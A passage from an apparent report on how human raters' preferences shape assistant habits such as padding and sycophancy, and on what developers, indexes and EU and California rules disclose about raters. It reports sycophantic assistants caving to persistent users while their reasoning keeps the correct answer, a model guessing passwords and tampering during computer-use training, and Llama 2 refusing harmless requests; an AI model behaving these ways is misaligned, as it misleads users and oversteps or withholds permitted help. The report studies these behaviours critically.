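Training on Arena data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

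LMArena has since changed its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score stays provisional until it has collected 2,000 new votes. Developers may still test unreleased variants privately and receive a sample of the votes. The new rules make it harder to advertise one model with another's score, but they don't stop a developer from tuning the released model to please voters.

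### Goblins in GPT-5

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities as one of its remedies after the GPT-4o episode.

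ChatGPT's Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The style's instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the mentions. To find what else caused them, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

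That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without those instructions. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the reward made the word more common, some of the resulting answers became sample answers for later training, and the model learned the habit again by imitating them. The sample answers for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. For that model's coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the creatures.

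This account is more persuasive than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit through training. It is less informative about raters because OpenAI does not say whether people or a model supplied the Nerdy reward. The case still shows how a slight preference in a reward can spread.

### Length and sycophancy in later models

Answer length has both risen and fallen across OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, averaged 2,904 characters for GPT-5, 4,222 for GPT-5.1 and 2,313 for GPT-5.5. Longer answers tend to score higher on the test, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Of the five models listed, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before this correction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

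Sycophancy remains common when a user keeps pushing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who holds a mistaken view and never gives it up. The simulated user argued with each assistant for up to 25 turns and adapted every message to the assistant's last reply. The table shows in how many of 100 conversations of each kind the assistant ended up stating the false belief or stereotype as a general truth.

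| Assistant | False belief, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include 2 to 8 conversations per assistant in which it did not start with the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, and a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these rates apply to assistants under pressure, not in everyday use. The benchmark did not include the GPT-4o of April 2025, so it can't show whether assistants have improved since then.

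Few of the failures happened because the model didn't know the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, but on turn 12 it agreed with a user who insisted that they use weight sensors. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to correct the user, but its reply left out the correction. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed.

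An assistant can also become more agreeable without new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the user. Placing the profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long, impersonal text lowered it slightly. The profiles were synthetic, but the result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute to sycophancy.

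Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. On a test of personal advice, the average sycophancy score rose from 47% in the base models to 78% after they were trained to imitate sample answers, and then to 79% after preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, a later stage that rewards checkable answers raised agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%, although no rater was involved in that reward.

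These results are evidence against the idea that raters alone make assistants sycophantic. Raters could still have an indirect influence, because developers often use chat models to write sample answers for training. If people's ratings had already made those models agreeable, a new model could learn the habit by imitating them, much as GPT-5.5 picked up goblins. GPT-4o also supplied many of the preference ratings for Tülu 3, so Tülu 3's result is better evidence about AI feedback than about human raters.

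## What developers say in their own documents

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery and the spread of goblins only after something had gone wrong. Developers also describe their models' habits in the research papers, launch posts, dataset cards, system cards and release notes that they publish routinely. Users could learn from these documents whether an assistant pads its answers or flatters, how strong the habit is, and whether the assistant learned it from raters.

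### Five questions to ask of a document

Researchers proposed standard forms for such information before chat assistants became common. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) recommends a short document for every released model, covering its intended uses, measured performance and limitations. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) recommends a similar document for every dataset, including who collected the data and how the developer paid them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) focuses on annotators, including how the developer chose them, instructed them and handled their disagreements.

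None of these proposals deals specifically with a bias that passes from raters through a reward model into an assistant. Together, though, they suggest five questions:

- Does the developer name the behaviour in words that a user would recognise?
- Does the developer link it to raters' choices, or admit that the cause is unknown?
- Does the developer give the size of the effect?
- Does the developer describe the raters and their instructions?
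- Does the developer explain what it did about the problem and what remains?

A full answer about the size of a bias needs two numbers: how strong the preference is among raters, and how often it appears in the assistant's answers. Both are needed because tuning can turn a 55% preference among raters into a habit that appears in 88% of answers. The five questions measure only disclosure, so a developer could answer all of them and still have a badly biased assistant.

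### The ChatGPT launch post

OpenAI (2022) listed five limitations when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. One was that the model often wrote too much and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI blamed over-optimization, as well as bias in the training data because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

This describes a habit that users would recognise and links it to the people who judged the answers. The word "look" matters because preferring answers that only look more comprehensive is rater bias, while preferring ones that really are could be good judgement.

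OpenAI gave no figure for how much too long the answers were or how often trainers chose the longer answer. It described the trainers' work but not who they were, how many there were or what instructions they followed. It offered no specific remedy for wordiness, only a plan to update the model regularly and an invitation to report problems.

OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. They also ranked alternative replies to messages in trainers' chats with the bot. Either job could have introduced a preference for long answers, because the model imitated the samples and later learned from the rankings. OpenAI did not specify whether trainers ranked replies to their own messages, which would matter for sycophancy.

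The post cites two papers, both by OpenAI researchers, to support its point about over-optimisation. As Stiennon and colleagues tuned summarisation models more strongly against a reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Gao and colleagues later studied this pattern in detail. Neither paper measured the preferences of ChatGPT's trainers, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

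OpenAI did not estimate how much each cause contributed. A developer could investigate this by showing trainers the finished assistant's long answers alongside shorter ones with the same content. If the trainers still pick the long answers, they have a length bias and may need new instructions. If they now prefer the short answers but the reward model scores the long ones higher, tuning has made answers longer than the trainers wanted, and a stronger penalty or fresh comparisons would be a better remedy.

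One of the post's sample exchanges shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. A user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepts the premise and describes an enjoyable visit in 45 words. ChatGPT's answer is about 180 words long. It begins by noting that Columbus died in 1506, then mostly imagines his surprise at skyscrapers, smartphones and modern opinion. A trainer should prefer ChatGPT's answer for its first sentence alone, but the dataset would also record a preference for the longer answer.

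### Research papers and dataset documentation

OpenAI had disclosed more about InstructGPT earlier that year. Ouyang and colleagues described their contractors and the instructions they gave them, and they suspected that those instructions were partly to blame for the model's excessive hedging. They gave an example of the hedging but did not count how often it happened. They suggested that collecting deliberately difficult examples could reduce the hedging.

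Their paper also warns more broadly that the contractors' beliefs, cultures and personal histories may have affected their judgements, and that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model. This is candid, but it doesn't give the direction of the bias, so users still don't know whether to expect answers that are too long, too cautious or too agreeable.

Bai and colleagues warned about broken links in Anthropic's 2022 data but did not say how often workers preferred answers that contained them. On the data's download page, Anthropic warns of upsetting content and advises developers to use the comparisons to train reward models, not to train a chatbot directly. It refers readers to the paper for details about the workers, so those who read only the page will miss the warning about broken links.

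*Llama 2* (2023) acknowledges that safety tuning sometimes made Meta's chat model too cautious, so that it tended to decline harmless requests or add too many warnings. The paper measures these refusals, describes the tests that annotators had to pass, and includes some of the instructions they were given. However, safety tuning used both sample answers and ratings, so readers cannot tell how much of the excess caution came from raters' choices.

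Nvidia's HelpSteer documentation is more useful on length because raters score an answer's verbosity separately from its helpfulness, so anyone can check whether the two rise together. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2 and reported a correlation of only 0.06. They also described the raters and the guidelines. A dataset's documentation can't show how raters' choices affect a finished assistant. Other developers may train on the same choices with different models and settings, so each would have to measure the effect.

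Among accounts of live products, Han and colleagues' description of the Meta AI chatbot's constant goodbyes comes closest to answering all five questions, but few of the chatbot's users will ever read the paper.

### What current system cards report

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how the company's raters, whom it calls reviewers, follow written guidelines and discuss them with the company in weekly meetings. OpenAI released the part of the guidelines that covered political and controversial topics, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. OpenAI also wrote that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about reviewers, because their backgrounds were another possible source of bias.

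The sections on training data in OpenAI's 2026 system cards contain no such breakdown. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July, mentions raters only as "human trainers" in a list of people who provide or generate data. In the training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published eight weeks later, OpenAI wrote only that it had used "diverse datasets" and filtered them. The later card gives readers even less information about raters, though its shorter wording is not evidence that human ratings mattered less for Astra.

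Both cards measure answer length, at least for health advice. On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, averages 1,764 characters per answer and GPT-6 Astra averages 1,760, down from 4,222 for GPT-5.1. Answers to clinicians are longer, at 3,228 and 3,185 characters. Both cards also correct the scores for length, as the GPT-5.5 card did.

These figures give a better idea of the problem's size than the launch post did, but OpenAI no longer gives a cause alongside them. In 2022 it described wordiness as a flaw the model had learned from its trainers. In the 2026 cards, it describes wordiness as a way for models to score too highly on a test.

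OpenAI could measure much more widely how often its models pad, use lists or flatter. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and had the new model rewrite the last reply. An automated system then labelled the replies for disallowed content. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI could check the same simulated replies for these habits before anyone outside the company uses a new model.

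Anthropic discloses a little more about who does the rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, has a paragraph headed "Crowd workers", which confirms that workers on outside platforms still choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The rest is about fair pay and safe workplaces. The paragraph does not say how many workers there are, where they live, what instructions they follow or how much their choices count in training.

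Pay and working conditions matter first for the workers' own sake. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that distressing work changes what raters prefer, a developer's standards for workers' wellbeing are also relevant to rater bias. Anthropic does not make that connection in the paragraph.

About a hundred pages later, Anthropic reports on sycophancy, which it defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Two AI models probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 test sessions, and a separate judge model scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 scored as less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models. In that section, Anthropic does not discuss what made any of the models sycophantic or what reduced their sycophancy.

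The scores are also hard to relate to everyday experience, because the judge rates every session for every fault, even when the fault was unlikely to come up. Suppose an assistant could flatter the user in only a tenth of the sessions, and scored 3 out of 10 in those and 0 in the rest. Its average would be 0.3, which looks negligible. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

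Anthropic (2026) summarises its cards in plainer language on its Transparency Hub. There, it reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The two models were similar on the eighth, dodging sensitive political or social questions. The summary's entry on training data lists user feedback as a possible source but does not mention crowd workers' choices. A reader who saw only the summary might conclude that no paid raters were involved.

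Anthropic traces habits to their causes when it considers them dangerous. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers, it noticed that a few exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing common ones. Anthropic built a separate test and found that all its released models tried to guess credentials every time, while Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in about 20% of attempts. An audit of all the computer-use exercises flagged about half for rewarding such tricks or making them possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed those from future training.

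That account describes the behaviour, its cause and size, the exercises behind it, the remedy, and what remains in the released model. Finding the cause was also useful in practice, because it led Anthropic to look for similar faults elsewhere. A comparable account of sycophancy would examine raters' choices in the same way.

### Known limitations in the release notes

After withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had given too little information. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates. The note for the withdrawn version had described GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

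OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggest that the company has mostly not kept its promise about limitations. Between the promise and 18 August 2026, the page gained about 30 entries. Only two have a heading for limitations, and both date from June 2025. One concerns an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode, which sometimes varied in tone or produced unintended sounds such as background music. The other lists features that o3-pro lacked, such as image generation. Neither entry covers the style of written answers.

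Many of the 30 entries announce new models, retirements or changes to OpenAI's published rules of behaviour. About ten describe updates to existing models or features, and of those only the one on voice lists limitations.

OpenAI did describe several changes of style in 2026, but only as improvements:

| Date | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 22 January | A more conversational default personality |
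| 10 February | A more measured and grounded tone |
| 3 March | Fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | Fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers |

Each improvement implies a fault in an earlier version. The May entry, for example, suggests that GPT-5.5 Instant had been writing too many long, bulleted answers. No earlier entry lists this as a limitation, so users learned of it from the announcement of the fix. The entries give no numbers, so users can't tell how much of the problem remains, or whether February's more measured tone corrected an excess in January's update.

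OpenAI's release notes mention some changes only after a problem. On 6 June 2025, the company announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier. The notes have no entry for the original release. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring detected more content that might break its rules. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar substitution, in which correcting length worsened something else, though OpenAI did not explain what linked the length change to the increase in such content.

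In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that in January it had shortened two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking-time settings, Standard and Light, because users preferred faster answers. It had also shortened the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI gave no figures for how the faster settings affected accuracy.

The notes also use people's preferences as evidence of quality. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that expert evaluators preferred o3-mini's answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time, citing better clarity and fewer serious errors. On LMArena's scale, one unit of extra length alone gives an answer the same 56% chance of winning. The experts may have been less swayed by length than LMArena's visitors, but readers cannot check because the entry does not compare the lengths of the two models' answers.

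The promise was about announcements of incremental updates, which this page collects. OpenAI also uses other channels. The page has no entry for the launch of GPT-5.1, for example, and the company describes some limitations in system cards and blog posts.

### The documents side by side

The table applies the five questions to one habit in each document. For the long system cards, it covers the sections on training data and on the behaviour itself.

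| Document | Behaviour | Link to raters | Size | Raters and instructions | Remedy and what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT launch post, 2022 | Wordy answers | Yes, along with over-optimization | None | Trainers' tasks only | General plan for updates |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Excessive hedging | Suspected, through the instructions | One example | Both described | Untested suggestion |
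| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Links that don't work | Yes | "Often" | Both described | Warning to workers; problem persisted |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Needless refusals and warnings | Only to safety tuning as a whole | Measured for refusals | Screening and some instructions | Problem acknowledged as remaining |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2, 2024 | Preference for wordiness | Yes | For raters only | Both described | New guidelines; correlation of 0.06 remains |
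| Han and colleagues, 2025 | Repeated farewells | Yes, to users' hearts | For users and assistant | Users, who have no instructions | Less weight on hearts; some effect remains |
| OpenAI, post on GPT-4o, 2025 | Sycophancy | Probable, to users' clicks | None | Clicks only | Withdrawal and new tests |
| OpenAI, release note, May 2026 | Long, bulleted answers | None | None | None | "Fewer" such answers |
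| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card, 2026 | Long health answers | None | For the assistant | Trainers mentioned | Adjusted test scores |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, 2026 | Long health answers | None | For the assistant | None | Adjusted test scores |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, 2026 | Sycophancy | None | Scores for comparing models | Tasks, pay and conditions | Improvement, with no remedy described |

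The older documents tend to name the cause of a model's habit without measuring how large the habit is, while the 2026 system cards report measurements but don't explain the cause. Only Han and colleagues link a measured bias in people's feedback to a measured change in an assistant. Research papers may do better at this because their readers expect evidence for causal claims, whereas system cards focus on whether a model is safe to release. All of these documents mention at least one such habit, so they probably make developers look more forthcoming than they usually are.

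### Why developers disclose less

Competition is one reason developers withhold details. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing details of the model's data and training method. Rating instructions largely describe how a developer wants its product to behave, and suppliers' contracts may forbid releasing the data.

These are good reasons to keep prompts and individual ratings private, but weaker reasons to withhold average answer length or the share of raters in each country. OpenAI published the nationalities of InstructGPT's contractors in 2022 and some of its guidelines in 2023, so it did not always consider such information too sensitive to publish. Privacy is a stronger argument when the group is small. With 19 survey replies, a table combining age, gender and nationality could identify someone, though separate totals for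 each trait would carry much less risk.

Another reason is that the developer may not know the cause. OpenAI trains on sample answers from people and existing models, and on a mix of reward signals. If the finished assistant flatters people, any of these or their combination could be the cause, so blaming paid raters might be wrong. But a developer can report that it does not know, list the possible causes and describe the tests it has run, as OpenAI partly did after the GPT-4o episode.

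Habits of style are also hard to describe. In August 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but said it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed. It called measuring and communicating such changes a research problem. That position was reasonable at the time, but Movva and colleagues have since shown that an automated method can find and name many of the features that distinguish preferred answers. A developer could apply similar methods to two versions of its own model.

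The strongest case for saying little about raters is that users experience an assistant's behaviour, not its training history. Knowing that a contractor once rewarded flattery doesn't help someone who gets flattering advice. Information about raters can also mislead, since their ages and nationalities predict little about what the assistant will do. Instructions given after training can affect behaviour too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other political viewpoints in 41.4% of answers without added instructions, but in 60.2% on Anthropic's website, where it has standing instructions to be even-handed.

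A system card should therefore describe the model's behaviour first. But tests catch only the habits their designers thought to include, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks when it launched the faulty version of GPT-4o. Knowing what caused one bad habit helps a developer predict which others to test for. It also guides the choice of fix, because new rating instructions won't work if the model learned to flatter from sample answers. Outside developers who want to reuse a preference dataset need to know the cause even more, since they will train different models on the same choices.

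### A statement that answers all five questions

The following limitation statement is fictional. The assistant, the raters and all the numbers are invented.

> On 2,000 everyday questions, an early version of the assistant wrote a median of 310 words, compared with 190 before preference training. Editors could cut at least a quarter of the text from 41% of its answers without losing anything the user had asked for. Raters' choices explain much of the increase. When two answers differed only in padding, raters chose the padded one 57% of the time (2,400 pairs, with a margin of error of 2 points). The raters were 620 contractors in 14 countries, and the 40 most active made 35% of the choices. Their original instructions asked them to pick the more helpful answer and did not mention length. The same raters later judged the training answers again, under instructions to give no credit for padding.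 Retraining on these new choices brought the median down to 225 words. The cause of the remaining 35 extra words is unknown. The released assistant learned from the new choices, but editors could still cut a quarter or more from 18% of its answers. The correction also raised the share of health answers that omitted an important warning from 2.0% to 3.5% (3,000 questions). The assistant's stated confidence and its agreement with users' mistakes did not change measurably. An appendix contains both sets of instructions and a summary of the raters' ages, education and first languages.

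A statement like this would let users judge the habit and help other developers avoid it, without revealing prompts, individual ratings or reward weights. A competitor could learn something from the rating instructions, so a cautious developer might publish only the passages about length.

Collecting the choices again and retraining would be the expensive part of the test. A developer could use a smaller model if it disclosed this, since the effect might differ in the larger one. If it skipped the test, it could still publish the figures for the raters and the assistant, and replace the causal claim with a statement that it had not tested the link.

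## What companies disclose on average and what the law asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the same 100 items, which gives a better idea of typical disclosure than a handful of selected documents. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to publish some facts about their training data.

### The Transparency Index

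A company earns one point for each item it discloses, from the energy used in training to its whistleblower policy. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

The drop probably overstates how much less companies now disclose. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and altered another 36, making several of them stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the index. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports, which often contained new information, but in 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Mistral stopped submitting a report, which may explain part of its 37-point fall. Meta submitted one in both years and still lost 29 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

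Twelve items concern how a company acquires data, and three cover data that people create for the model, including ratings. A company earns one point for naming its largest sources of such data, one for disclosing the instructions it gives workers, and one for describing the workers' pay, location and protections.

| Company | Sources | Instructions | Pay, location and protections |
|---|---|---|---|
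| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's zeros can be inferred from Anthropic's because, according to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic missed, one for rewarding people who report flaws and one for its data retention policy. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of the twelve points on data acquisition. Google and Meta earned four each. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek earned two each, so each missed at least one of the three points on human-made data.

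### What it takes to earn a point

The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which publishes the index, explains Anthropic's three zeros. Anthropic said it gets human-made data from internal teams and various outside vendors, but it didn't name the vendors and called further details proprietary. It had published wellbeing standards for crowd workers but no pay figures. Anthropic had also described its rating instructions in earlier RLHF research, but the scorers gave no credit for this because it was unclear whether the company still used them. That seems fair, since old instructions can't explain the habits of a model trained on new ones.

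AI21 earned all three points. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company states that its annotators are an in-house team in Israel who earn between $60,000 and $150,000 a year. They look for bias, toxicity, misinformation, contradictions, and outdated or wrong facts, and they write a better answer when they rate one poorly. "Bias" here means prejudice in the model's answers, such as a political slant, rather than bias in the annotators' own judgements. The description does not mention length, formatting or flattery. With these details, an outsider could at least ask whether salaried employees in one country judge answers as the model's users would.

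Companies can earn points for disclosures that contain little detail. AI21's account of its preference data closely follows the sample answer that the index supplies, down to the phrase "candidate responses that humans select between". The account may well be accurate, but it adds little to the sample. AI21 also received the point for listing its ways of acquiring data, although it left out human annotation.

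Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, earned its point for labour practices by stating that it did not know its suppliers' practices. The scoring rules allow this on the grounds that it is useful to know which facts a developer lacks. Writer disclosed more about its instructions to annotators. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, annotators ranked answers for DPO by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent, and received feedback on their early work. Writer also reported 20 million pairs of alignment data. At a minute per pair, rating them would take one person about 170 years of full-time work. Models may have made many of the choices, but Writer did not say what share humans made.

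IBM scored 95 points, the highest total in the index's history. It earned all three points on human-made data by stating only that it had acquired no new data of this kind. Under the index's rules, an existing preference dataset counts as public data, so a developer could train on thousands of human choices from such a dataset and truthfully give the same answer. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* also lists chat models from Mistral and Microsoft among those that generated IBM's synthetic data. If human ratings had shaped those models, some of the resulting tendencies could have passed to IBM's model without IBM hiring any raters.

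None of the index's 100 items is about rater bias itself. A company can score 100 without reporting how many raters it used, how often they agreed, or whether they preferred longer answers. The index can also leave out companies that do publish such facts. For example, Nvidia declined to take part, though its HelpSteer papers describe its raters and their guidelines in detail.

### The EU's public training summary

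The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The summary is mainly meant to help people, such as a novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her books, enforce their rights, especially copyright and data protection. It is not meant to explain a model's behavior, such as why an assistant flatters its users.

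The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published in July, includes a six-page form that providers must follow. The form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline", covers data for alignment and fine-tuning as well as the much larger body of text used earlier in training. Section 2.6 is for sources that fit nowhere else, and it lists labels commissioned from people and human data from reinforcement learning as examples. The Commission also invites providers to mention demographic characteristics of the data where these are readily available. A developer could describe its raters in those two places.

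The table compares the form with two filed summaries, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026).

| Part of the form | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of text | Includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" | Includes human-generated text; no mention of preferences |
| Other characteristics of the data | No entry | Range of topics, regions, languages and formats |
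| User data | Feedback buttons, chats from users who allow it, and employees' use of internal models | Use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Language, vision and speech models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 models, and specialised models |
| Section 2.6, other sources | Acquired physical texts | Data that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created |

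According to Anthropic's summary, preference data helped train Claude Opus 5, and clicks on feedback buttons may have too. The summary doesn't specify whether people or models made the preference judgements. Section 2.6 lists only physical texts, but Anthropic's system cards mention crowd workers, so it would be a mistake to conclude from that section that Anthropic commissioned no ratings.

If Anthropic commissioned ratings for this model, section 2.6 would have been the natural place to describe them. But Anthropic could have counted ratings from an outside vendor as private third-party data, which has its own section. Anthropic says there only that the data covers "diverse domains and content types". The summary alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic broke the rules.

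OpenAI used section 2.6 to describe work it commissioned from people. Its one example is data representing real-world knowledge work, which sounds more like sample tasks and answers than choices between two replies. The summary does not mention ratings or feedback buttons, but this is not evidence that OpenAI stopped using them. "Human-generated text" and data from vendors could both include raters' work.

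The synthetic data entry may matter more for habits inherited from older models. OpenAI states that it generated some of the data with models from the GPT-4 family, so human ratings of those models could still influence GPT-5.2. OpenAI does not specify in the summary which GPT-4 models it used or whether it filtered out unwanted habits.

The form's size bands also tend to hide the data that raters supply. Both companies ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. At that scale, a million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, counting the prompt and both answers, would make up at most 0.01% of the text, yet they could strongly influence how the assistant writes.

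OpenAI also states that its disclosures for GPT-5.2 apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If a later release used feedback differently, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, the summary would not show the change unless OpenAI revised the text to describe user feedback more specifically.

### How good the published summaries are

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and Mistral at first gave only brief descriptions of their data, far short of what the form requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026.

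Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026, although the model had been on the EU market since December 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. Anthropic, by contrast, dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 the day it placed the model on the market.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Each graded summary has one grade for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct it is) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it).

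| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

The best grades went mostly to smaller European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The large American companies mostly got about a C for transparency. Their lawyers may advise them to write less because several face copyright claims. Still, the high grades show that the form allows clear answers.

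These grades cover the whole summary, so they are a poor measure of what a company discloses about raters. OpenAI's summary has a higher transparency grade than Anthropic's, even though only Anthropic's mentions preference data. Blankvoort and colleagues based the grades on 242 questions, of which 46 concern web-crawled data, 14 concern user data, and 28 cover synthetic data and other sources together. The grades for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark therefore don't show whether Google or Meta described their raters.

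The Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models from IBM and Writer, two of the three highest scorers in the Transparency Index, are also on the list, which suggests that a company that is open in one setting isn't always open in another. The Lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some entries may be wrong. For example, providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they placed on the EU market before August 2025. Writer's Palmyra X5 was already the company's flagship in May 2025, so its summary may not be due yet.

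Since enforcement began, the AI Office has been investigating whether providers comply, according to a Euractiv report cited by the AI Accountability Lab. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even strict enforcement would improve disclosure about raters only a little. A provider could satisfy an inspector by adding a sentence to section 2.6 saying that it paid people to compare answers, without disclosing what those people preferred.

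### Who gets to see the answers

The EU also has more probing questions, but the public doesn't see the answers. The questions are in a documentation form that is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. In the form, a provider describes how it obtained its training data, including the methods and resources it used for annotation, and any measures it took to address identifiable biases in the data. A provider could reasonably complete the entry on biases by describing its checks for stereotypes, without considering whether raters favour long answers.

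The AI Office and national authorities can request these two answers. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of facts, covering the types of data, where it came from and how the provider curated it. They don't receive the entry on bias, although they may have to deal with an assistant that pads its answers or flatters users.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. For labeled data, the developer must describe the types of labels. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover preference datasets. But a developer could comply by stating that the labels record which of two answers a person preferred.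 The law does not require developers to describe the raters, their instructions or any bias in their choices.

| Requirement | What it covers about human labels | What it covers about bias | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
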